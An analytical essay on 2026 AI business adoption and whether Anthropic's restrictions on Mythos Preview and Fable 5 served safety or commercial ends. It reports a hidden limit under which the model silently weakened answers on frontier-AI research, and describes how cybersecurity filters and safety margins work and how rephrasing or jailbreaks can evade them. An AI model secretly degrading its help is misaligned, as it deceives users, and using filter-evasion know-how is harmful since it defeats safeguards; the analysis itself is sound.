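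The evidence for the rush consists mostly of remarks by executives and anonymous sources. Bank chiefs on an earnings call have good reason to sound well prepared, and a company can ask to test a model without spending anything. The remarks show that the news got Anthropic into conversations with some of the world's richest customers, but not how much those customers went on to buy.

### Which vendors businesses paid

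Payment records are a better guide to purchases. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and invoices, publishes a monthly index of the share of its US business customers that pay for AI. In April 2026, the month of the Mythos announcement, the share paying Anthropic rose 3.8 percentage points to 34.4%. The share paying OpenAI fell 2.9 points to 32.3%, putting Anthropic ahead for the first time.

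Mythos may not explain this gain, because Anthropic's share had already been growing for a year. In April 2025 fewer than 8% of businesses paid the company, according to VentureBeat (2026). By March 2026 the figure was 30.6%, an average gain of a little over two points a month before more than a small circle of people could have heard of Mythos. The gain in April 2026 was less than two points above that average. Even that excess might have come from other products, because almost none of these businesses could buy Mythos Preview.

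The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only 0.2 percentage points in April, to 50.6%, so Anthropic's new customers that month were mostly companies already paying for AI. Many of them did not have to drop another vendor. In Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Combined with the April shares, that implies about 44% of businesses paid at least one of the two vendors and about 23% paid both.

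The pattern continued into the autumn. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported October figures of 44.8% for Anthropic, 40.6% for OpenAI and 56.8% for AI of any kind. Since April, the two vendors had gained a combined 18.7 points, while the figure for AI of any kind had risen by 6.2. Even if every new buyer of AI had signed up with both vendors, new buyers would account for only 12.4 of the 18.7 points.

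October's figures also provide a small test of how businesses respond to a new model they can buy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and, unlike Mythos Preview, it soon went on sale widely. Yet in October the share of businesses paying OpenAI did not change, and their spending on its tokens grew by 2.1%. Anthropic's token spending grew by 0.5%. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, gained the most customers that month, and its share rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes the gain to its coding product and a popular consumer agent.

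Business adoption of AI did jump after one earlier launch, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and has risen steadily since, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. ChatGPT was a kind of product most businesses had never used. Later models, however powerful, improved on something they already knew about, which may be why news of them produced no comparable jump.

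Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses, all of them Ramp customers, and leaves out free tools and anything paid for outside Ramp. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud may appear to be paying only Amazon. The large banks that sought Mythos are unlikely to pay their AI bills through Ramp, so the index could have missed almost all of their demand.

Surveys reach other businesses and produce very different totals. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares three of the main estimates.

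| Source | Who and when | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one part of the business | Nearly 90% |
| Ramp index | Ramp's US business customers, September 2026 | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| US Census Bureau survey | A representative sample of US businesses, to 3 May 2026 | Use in the previous two weeks | 19.8% |

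More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, which helps explain why its figure is so high. The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American business. It is consistent with the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Those firms had the same access to news about Mythos as everyone else. None of the three percentages shows why a company started using AI, nor would a higher one in a later survey.

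A vendor's income depends more on which customers it has than on how many. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. These are mostly technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. A business in that top 1% typically spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median business spends $16.32. A vendor could therefore gain more revenue if news of a model led a few software companies to move their engineers to it than if the news led thousands of ordinary companies to try a subscription.

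### How OpenAI's customers used stronger models

The most direct study of demand for capability comes from OpenAI itself. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, by the economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, was published on 2 December 2026. It examines how businesses used the company's frontier reasoning models over a period that included the releases of GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 at the start of September. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and businesses typically use one for harder and longer tasks. The sample was users of ChatGPT Business, which companies buy online, and ChatGPT Enterprise, which they buy by contract.

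Weekly requests to frontier models per active user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Requests to all models rose 1.4-fold, so the frontier models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold.

That could mean employees found new work for frontier models or moved existing work to them. Suppose an employee sent 100 requests a week in April, 10 of them to a frontier model. By November the same employee would send 140, with 35 going to a frontier model. Other requests would have risen from 90 to 105, so this employee has found new work for the stronger model. Now suppose 30 of the 100 requests in April went to a frontier model. By November it would be 105 out of 140. Other requests would have halved from 70 to 35, so this employee has mostly moved existing work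 to the stronger model. If the frontier share in April was above 16%, other requests must have fallen.

The study measures how heavily existing users used the models. A company that signed up because of the news and then used ChatGPT about as much as everyone else would leave the average unchanged. The average could also rise if light users left. The 3.5-fold increase is therefore good evidence that business users will use stronger models when they have them, but weak evidence about whether announcements bring in buyers.

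Something other than the models may also have raised the figures. OpenAI changed its products during the year. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside its original audience of software developers. The Codex data don't measure what happened inside ChatGPT, but they show that habits were changing quickly, partly because of the tool around the model. A larger usage allowance, or a change in which model ChatGPT picks by default, could also move requests to frontier models even if users hadn't read about them.

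Mokski and Sarkar also used GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional tasks, to compare how much GPT-5.6 had improved at the work of different departments. The frontier models' share of use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between departments that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which here is 0.34² ≈ 0.12, or about 12%. The rest came from other factors, including chance.

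With only 19 departments, chance could account for the whole relationship. The usual test compares the correlation r with the number of observations n:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)) = 0.34 × √(17 / 0.884) ≈ 1.49

With 19 observations, t has to reach about 2.11 to pass the conventional 5% test. If capability gains and usage growth were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed 0.34 would still turn up about 15% of the time. The data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.69. A correlation of 0.34 would have needed about 34 departments to pass, and more if departments influence each other, as those in the same company probably do.

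The comparison is still more informative than its size suggests. News of GPT-5.6 reached every department at once, and the price of a ChatGPT plan presumably didn't depend on whether the user worked in sales or engineering. If publicity or price alone had driven usage, it probably wouldn't have grown faster where the model had improved more. A positive correlation is therefore a hint that people responded to what the model could do for them. The economists claimed only that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" and acknowledged that they leave out other influences.

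OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it suggests that customers will want the larger models the company trains next. But Ramp's data also support it. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, tracked companies from the first month in which they spent $100 on AI. Frontier models, which he defined as those priced above $15 per million output tokens, accounted for 25% of their spending after that month and 64% by the twenty-first. Businesses apparently move to stronger models as they gain experience, which would raise demand for frontier models even in a year without dramatic announcements.

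### Revenue through 2026

If news of Mythos brought customers to Anthropic, the company's revenue should show some sign of it. Blodget (2026) gives the figures for the first half of the year in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, and Nolan (2026) gives those for the third quarter, from the company's amended share filing, in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

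| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase | Mythos-class models on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.8 billion | | None |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | Mythos Preview for partners; Fable 5 on general sale for three days |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | Fable 5 from 1 July, Fable 5.1 from 1 September |

Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, by about 144%, when ordinary customers could read about its best model but not buy it. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, once the model was on general sale. The news may have caused the second-quarter surge by making Anthropic's other models more attractive, or the surge may have continued a rise that Ramp's figures suggest was already under way. Visa, for example, reported that its AI bill doubled from February to March, according to Mousavizadeh and Ayles.

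The slowdown may have been sharper than the quarterly figures imply. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $65 billion in July, which is about $5.4 billion for the month. That leaves $11.6 billion of the quarter's revenue for August and September, an average of $5.8 billion a month. If revenue grew steadily from July, it grew by only 4% or 5% a month, compared with an average of about 35% a month between the first and second quarters. Blodget made a similar calculation from a preliminary total of $16.8 billion and concluded that growth had almost stopped. But companies differ in how they annualise revenue. If Anthropic based the $65 billion on the last days of July, revenue for the whole month was lower and later growth was faster.

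Most of the proposed explanations have nothing to do with news. Blodget suggested a seasonal lull, a shortage of computing capacity, weaker demand and a shift to cheaper Chinese models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed customers' objections to Fable's data rules, several unpopular Opus models, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Astra came out less than four weeks before the quarter ended, so it can't have been a major cause.

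Capacity limits make demand harder to measure, because a vendor that has run out of computing power gets complaints instead of revenue from additional customers. In May the newsletter item *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026) reported that a shortage of computing power had already made Anthropic's service worse, and that Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget on Claude. Uber clearly wanted the product, but a customer in that position can't buy much more that year, whatever the vendor announces next.

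Price cuts account for little of the slowdown directly. According to the amended filing, lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back gives revenue of $17.6 billion and growth of 52% instead of 47%, still far below 144%. Anthropic may also have sold more because it charged less, in which case the cuts reduced revenue by less than $600 million overall.

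According to *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and said that more than half came from businesses. After a small rise in October, spending on OpenAI by Ramp's customers fell by 6.2% in November, while their spending on Anthropic rose by 5.5% and their total spending across all vendors rose by 0.6%. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 that month. Thanksgiving also slowed spending, but that would not explain why spending rose on one vendor and fell on the other.

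### What investors made of the news

Share prices are an unreliable measure of demand. They react to capability news within hours, but they reflect investors' guesses about future profits, sometimes those of a different company from the one in the news. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%, losing almost $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that capable models would now need fewer chips. At the time, DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's US download chart. Nvidia's sales kept growing, and by that summer its shares had passed their earlier peak.

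Investors and customers again diverged in the autumn of 2026. SpaceXAI lost value after the Democrats won the November elections, because of Musk's ties to President Trump, even though it had just recorded the fastest growth in business customers of any vendor in Ramp's index. Kharazian thought investors had overreacted. Anthropic was not yet publicly traded when its third-quarter revenue became known in October, but its implied value on prediction markets fell by only about 4%, according to Mowshowitz, who thought traders already knew about the company's difficulties. Blodget linked the slowdown to falling share prices at companies such as CoreWeave, which had borrowed heavily to rent out computing power for AI.

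### News, capability or price

The hardest question is which part of a launch buyers respond to. A vendor usually publishes impressive test results, puts a more capable model on sale and changes its prices in the same week. Fable 5.2, for example, was a fifth cheaper per token than its predecessor. In April, the month Mythos was announced, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and was also giving away use of Codex. If more customers had chosen OpenAI that month, nobody could have told from the payment records whether they came for the model or the free offer.

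Lower prices are a strong candidate explanation for the growth in use in the later months. By Kharazian's figures, the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in one autumn month, while total AI spending rose 1.65%. If spending on tokens was roughly flat, businesses must have bought about 27% more of them, an increase that would barely have shown in a vendor's revenue. Businesses were not simply moving to weaker models, since the most advanced models' share of spending rose to 69.5% in October from 67.7%. In December Kharazian argued that price cuts at every level explained falling bills better than a switch to cheap models did.

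Open-weight models accounted for only about 1% of the business spending that Ramp could see, a figure that excludes companies running the models on their own machines. Yet Kharazian thinks they limit what the large vendors can charge, much as a budget airline holds down fares on routes where it carries few passengers. A capable new open-weight model could therefore lower OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue even if hardly any of their customers adopted it.

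A vendor could separate these influences by offering a new model to a randomly chosen half of its business customers a month early, or by cutting the price for a random half without changing the model, and then comparing what the two halves bought. Vendors already release models in stages and negotiate individual discounts, so they may have some of the data. But the partners for Mythos Preview were chosen because they defended or maintained critical software, and they would have spent differently from other customers even without early access.

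The answer affects how much pressure a safeguard has to withstand. If businesses buy mainly on price, a vendor can keep an irritating filter and make up for it with a discount. But if they buy for capability, a filter that sends their requests to a weaker model takes away what they are paying for. The customers who provide most of the revenue probably buy more for capability, since they use the strongest models most heavily. About half of the businesses that pay either OpenAI or Anthropic also pay the other, so many of them can move blocked work to a rival the same day.

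## Are models restricted because of danger or for the vendor's benefit?

If businesses buy AI for its capability, a vendor that limits its strongest model turns away some of its best customers, so it needs a reason to do so. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic gave six reasons. The table shows where it gave each reason and what should end the limit if that reason is genuine.

| Stated reason | Where Anthropic gave it | What should end the limit |
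|---|---|---|
| The model would help attackers | Mythos Preview; Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters | Filters that reliably stop the harmful uses |
| Defenders need time to repair software | Mythos Preview | Repairs to the flaws that such models can find |
| Filters are not ready | Mythos Preview | Filters that hold up when experts attack them |
| Rivals would copy the model or use it to build their own | Fable 5 | Nothing obvious, as long as the vendor is ahead |
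| National security | Fable 5's limits on AI development | Nothing obvious, as long as the US has adversaries |
| Too little computing capacity | Fable 5 subscriptions | More computers |

Reasons with no natural end deserve more suspicion, because a vendor can go on giving them for as long as they suit it.

A vendor can also be sincere about a danger and still profit from a restriction, so it helps to look at how the restriction works. The first test is whether it matches the stated danger. A filter against hacking, for example, should not block tax questions. The second is whether it also applies to favoured customers. Some exemptions are reasonable, such as one for a hospital's security team, but they should depend on what the customer will do with the model, not on what it pays. The third is whether the restriction ends when the stated reason for it does.

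### What Mythos Preview could do

A software flaw does no harm until someone builds an exploit, a working method of attack that uses it. Building an exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was very good at both.

The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring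 LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one, and they called this a primary motive for the limited release.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises of that difficulty before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

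The simulated company had nobody defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A month later, a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, a gap that large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed that simulation before.

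The main challenge came from Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE competes with Anthropic's offer by running its own system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight that he tried, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, but one small model worked out the whole chain of errors behind it.

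However, isolating the right piece of code is much of the work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models were told where to look and given hints about what to look for. Fort later published a test that shows why this matters. He gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there.

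Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed. A model that catches all 10 but also raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the sound ones will report 6,670 flaws:

10 + 9,990 × 2/3 = 6,670

Only one alarm in 667 would be real. This figure probably overstates the problem, because ordinary code is likely to cause fewer false alarms than code that looks almost exactly like a known flaw. Fort responds that a well-designed system around a cheap model can weed out the errors, and he says his company's system does.

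The small models were also worse at building exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, though several suggested other workarounds, which Fort had not tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, likewise found that Mythos was a major advance in exploit development.

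So the danger was real, at least for exploits. For finding flaws, it was less specific to Mythos Preview, because a skilled attacker could already have got some of the same help from a model that anyone can download.

### Who got it, and on what terms

Project Glasswing's eleven named partners at launch were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Apple; the network-equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and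 promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

At those prices, the software overhaul that would cost $4,000 with Fable 5.2 would cost $15,000. The credits would pay for about 6,700 such overhauls, or about 130 for each of roughly 50 organisations. The credits are worth $100 million at list price and probably cost Anthropic much less to provide, but they make it hard to argue that the scheme's early months were a way to charge the partners more.

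The stated danger explains the choice of most partners, because a flaw in Windows, Linux or Amazon's cloud exposes an enormous number of other organisations. It explains JPMorgan less well, because the bank mainly protects its own systems, and other banks could fairly ask why it was chosen over them. Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers, but anyone choosing partners purely for defence would have picked them too, so we can infer little about the motive from their inclusion. Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic in AI, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to keep the model from its rivals.

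The terms allowed partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, although it was also Anthropic's best model for reasoning and office work. A law firm that wanted help with contracts could not buy it, even though that use posed no danger to anyone's software. Anthropic said it had no filter good enough to separate office work from cybersecurity uses, and wanted to test new filters on a weaker Opus model first.

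Anthropic's own staff were exempt from these restrictions. They had the model from 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review, and Anthropic stated in a risk report that they used it heavily for coding and generating data. Exempting staff is consistent with a worry about hackers, but it also gave Anthropic several months' use of a tool that its competitors could not buy for their own research.

No rule forced Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's safety framework, under which it judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. That is probably because the framework was aimed at other dangers, such as biological weapons and models that act against their developers, and because a wave of ordinary hacking would be very harmful without counting as a catastrophe. Critics could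 instead take the footnote as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but this is less likely.

### Publicity and premium prices

Altman and Cembalest both thought that withholding the model had advertised it, and the decision clearly did attract attention from banks and governments. But Anthropic could have had most of that publicity by announcing that the model was dangerously capable and selling it with filters a week later. Publicity is therefore a stronger reason to make the announcement than to keep refusing customers for two months afterward.

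OpenAI has a similar scheme for its own cyber-capable models, although Altman said on the same podcast that the company would err towards broader releases. Both vendors may see the same danger, or both may have found that exclusive access sells. The schemes look too similar from outside to tell which explanation is right.

Another possible motive for restricting a model is to charge a few customers a high price. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this might have reflected the cost of running a very large model on hardware that didn't quite suit it. It predicted that the cost would fall to about twice that of Opus by the end of 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale at about twice the Opus price in June, half a year early, so either costs fell faster than predicted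 or the first price included a premium. From then on, though, Anthropic charged vetted customers, who had access to a model with fewer safeguards, the same price as everyone else.

### Did the limit end when it should have?

Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos Preview implied different end dates. Defenders clearly still needed time in June. When the model was announced, over 99% of the flaws it had found were unrepaired, according to a summary of Anthropic's technical post. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them now took longer than finding them. Publishing a flaw also lets attackers try to exploit it before everyone has installed the repair. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw.

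Anthropic therefore relied on its filters when it released Fable 5, but its statements about its safeguards are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which the company and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". On 9 June it released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. It had submitted its draft share filing on 1 June, so a sceptic could suspect that the release had more to do with investors than with the filters.

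A kinder explanation is that Anthropic wanted filters that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones. It admitted at launch that it had accepted broader filters for Fable 5 than it would have liked so that it could release the model sooner. Even so, a company can hardly design such filters, have outsiders attack them for over 1,000 hours and write a 319-page report in one week. The filters almost certainly existed on 2 June, and the statement was misleading about how far off a release was.

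The closed list of partners lasted longer, for six months. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Security teams can apply for access to the most capable cyber models instead of needing an invitation. In June Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it opened the list about two months before the earliest date in that forecast.

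### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had withheld a model on similar grounds seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own copy, made with cloud computing worth an estimated $50,000.

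By mid-April, an outside body had directly tested Mythos Preview's harmful ability. The danger OpenAI described with GPT-2 was largely a forecast, because nobody had shown that fluent machine-written text would do more damage than text from cheap human writers. This difference weakens the comparison people often make with GPT-2 to suggest that vendors raise false alarms, a comparison made more tempting because Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

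OpenAI's commercial motive was also weaker in 2019. It had no product to sell, although attention may have helped it attract investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI lifted the limit in steps within nine months, as it had said it might. The episode shows that restricting a model delays others only briefly, because once they know it is possible they can build their own, as two graduates did in six months.

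### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5's limit on AI research was different because it hindered Anthropic's competitors, among others. It covered work on frontier language models, such as designing the chips that train them or the software that spreads training across many machines. The original system card described the limit in a few paragraphs. The blogger Simon Willison quoted them the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, a title that summed up the complaint.

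When Anthropic's system detected such a request, it would weaken the answer without telling the user. The card named three possible methods: altering the request before the model received it, adding a pattern to the model's internal activity to steer its behaviour, or retraining a small part of the model. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* reproduces the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

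The limit drew immediate criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly, according to Goldman. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, complained that people building AI for cancer research would get worse help. His example was probably too broad, since the limit targeted the construction of frontier models, but researchers could not find out whether it applied to them.

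Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that blocked requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Companies using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the corresponding changes on 11 June.

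Secrecy made the limit much harder to defend as a safeguard. A biologist whose question goes to a weaker model sees a notice and can complain or ask another vendor. An engineer who unknowingly receives a deliberately poor answer about a training program may spend weeks acting on it. If the system misjudged the request, the engineer won't know to report the mistake, so Anthropic loses its best source of information about false positives. Although the limit affected few requests, everyone working in AI had to wonder whether each disappointing answer was deliberate. Lambert, the open-model researcher, thought a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is itself misaligned.

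Secrecy can make a filter harder to evade, because a visible block shows people which requests it catches and they can rephrase those requests until one gets through. Anthropic hinted at a drawback of this kind when it warned that users might see more false positives after the change. But Anthropic had chosen visible filters against hackers and makers of biological weapons, who could exploit them in the same way, so it would be strange to need more secrecy against a rival laboratory.

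Anthropic has a better defence for having a limit at all. It mainly cited concern about less careful developers, though it admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, which it called standard in the industry. It had disclosed the limit, though deep in a long document. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also pointed out that nobody had to use Fable, because Opus 4.8 was still available on the same conditions as before.

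Even in its visible form, the limit does not closely match Anthropic's concern about developers with poor safeguards, because the filter responds to the subject of a request rather than the requester's safety record. The launch announcement described vetted access for cybersecurity and biology but none for AI development, so a careful laboratory had no way to earn an exemption. Anthropic hoped to narrow its biology filters soon, but gave no condition under which developers would get full help with frontier models.

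Anthropic gave itself the biggest exemption. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow progress at the frontier, the leading laboratory should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Other laboratories catching up would not, by definition, move the frontier. Anthropic could reply that having more laboratories at the frontier would increase the pressure to race and the chance that one of them would be careless. That is a serious argument, but to accept it, outsiders must also accept that Anthropic is the safer company to have in the lead.

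After the reversal, the company also justified its filters as a way to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. A limit for that purpose would depend on who the customer was and where, but this one applied equally to an American university.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, doesn't blame Anthropic for refusing to help competitors. He thinks its safety arguments work so well because the company sincerely believes them, even though the resulting policies keep suiting its business. He also predicted that Anthropic would increasingly restrict the API in the name of safety while offering the same abilities through its own products. In December, Anthropic was still selling its main general model, Fable 5.2, through the API, so the prediction has not come true so far, at least for that model.

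### Copying by rivals

Distillation, or training a rival model on another model's answers, raises a similar conflict of interest. It is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported finding large-scale distillation attempts meant to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and argued that copies of Fable 5's abilities could spread without any safeguards. Anthropic now sends requests that look like part of such an attempt to Opus 4.8 instead.

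The safety argument is sound but incomplete. If someone copies a model's skill at biology, the copy won't have Anthropic's filters, and if its weights are open, no one can control it. But copies also cost Anthropic money. In Thompson's pessimistic case for the big laboratories, they spend tens of billions of dollars on models that others copy and sell cheaply.

A vendor that cared only about safety would let a developer copy its model if the developer kept equivalent filters. Anthropic's ban on building competing models has no such exception, so the ban protects its business, and danger can justify only part of it. A developer trying to copy a model also still gets answers from Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best general model until the day before. This arrangement slows the spread of the newest abilities but does little to slow the spread of older ones.

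### Rationing for lack of capacity

Anthropic also placed a limit on Fable 5 that it never presented as a safeguard. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra for it until the company had more capacity. Companies that paid by the token had full access from the first day. The government's order interrupted the plan after three days.

Even when a shortage of computers is real, the vendor decides whom to ration, and here that choice was commercial. Thompson cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription bought up to $8,000 worth of Claude tokens at API prices. If computers are scarce, a vendor has a strong financial reason to limit subscribers who use their full allowance first.

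Customers could tell Fable 5's quotas from its filters by whether paying more removed them. A subscriber could pay to exceed the quota, which existed because of cost, but nobody could pay to get past the cybersecurity filter, because criminals can pay too.

The role of computing capacity in restricting Mythos Preview was disputed. At the end of April the White House opposed a plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, citing security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). That may have been true for 120 organisations,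 but the rationing of Fable 5 less than six weeks later showed that compute did limit access for the general public.

A shortage of computing capacity does not by itself explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. If capacity had been the only obstacle, Anthropic could have sold access to anyone at $125 per million output tokens, or raised the price until demand fell to what it could serve. Instead, it limited access to a list that no company could pay to join. The shortage may still have made the decision easier, because Anthropic gave up fewer sales than it would have if it could have served everyone.

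## What happens when filters block paying customers' work?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it told customers that the filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes stop harmless work. By November it reported far fewer blocks. A customer whose work is no longer blocked can't tell whether the company built more accurate filters or let more dangerous requests through to keep its customers happy.

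### How the filters act on a request

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes a cybersecurity filter with two stages. The first is a probe, which screens all traffic for patterns in the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Certain patterns tend to appear when a conversation is about cybersecurity, and the probe passes those conversations to a separate language model, the classifier. The combined results of the probe and the classifier determine whether Fable may answer. Screening with the probe first presumably means Anthropic doesn't have to run a second language model on every conversation.

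Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated testing systems generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works alone, because those make large-scale misuse possible. For the biology classifier, Anthropic turns written rules about what to allow and what to block into training examples, so an unclear rule can produce thousands of wrong blocks.

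Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic allows some cybersecurity requests, allows others but monitors them, and blocks the rest. Blocked requests go to a fallback model, which is still Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity but has been the newer Opus 5 for biology since the summer.

The filter removes the benefit of the stronger model for a would-be hacker. It triggered so consistently in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. An honest security engineer whose work resembles hacking closely enough to trigger the filter also gets Opus 4.8.

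### The safety margin

A programmer who asks why a function crashes on very long input may want to repair the function or attack it. The classifier can only estimate how likely the request is to be harmful, and the vendor chooses how high that estimate must be before the filter blocks the request.

Anthropic deliberately sets the filter's threshold low. The filter is meant to stop clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could serve attack or defence. As a safety margin, it also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic said in its post on Fable 5's return to the market that it had made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

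Widening a filter's safety margin blocks a lot of routine programming and very few additional attacks. The filter already blocks the most obvious attacks, and most requests that look only slightly like an attack come from people with ordinary jobs, because honest requests are so much more common.

The margin also limits the damage when someone tricks the filter. A weak jailbreak may get only an answer that was probably harmless, and an attacker has to push much further to reach the dangerous material. A vendor that narrows the margin loses some of this protection, even if its filter catches as many straightforward requests as before.

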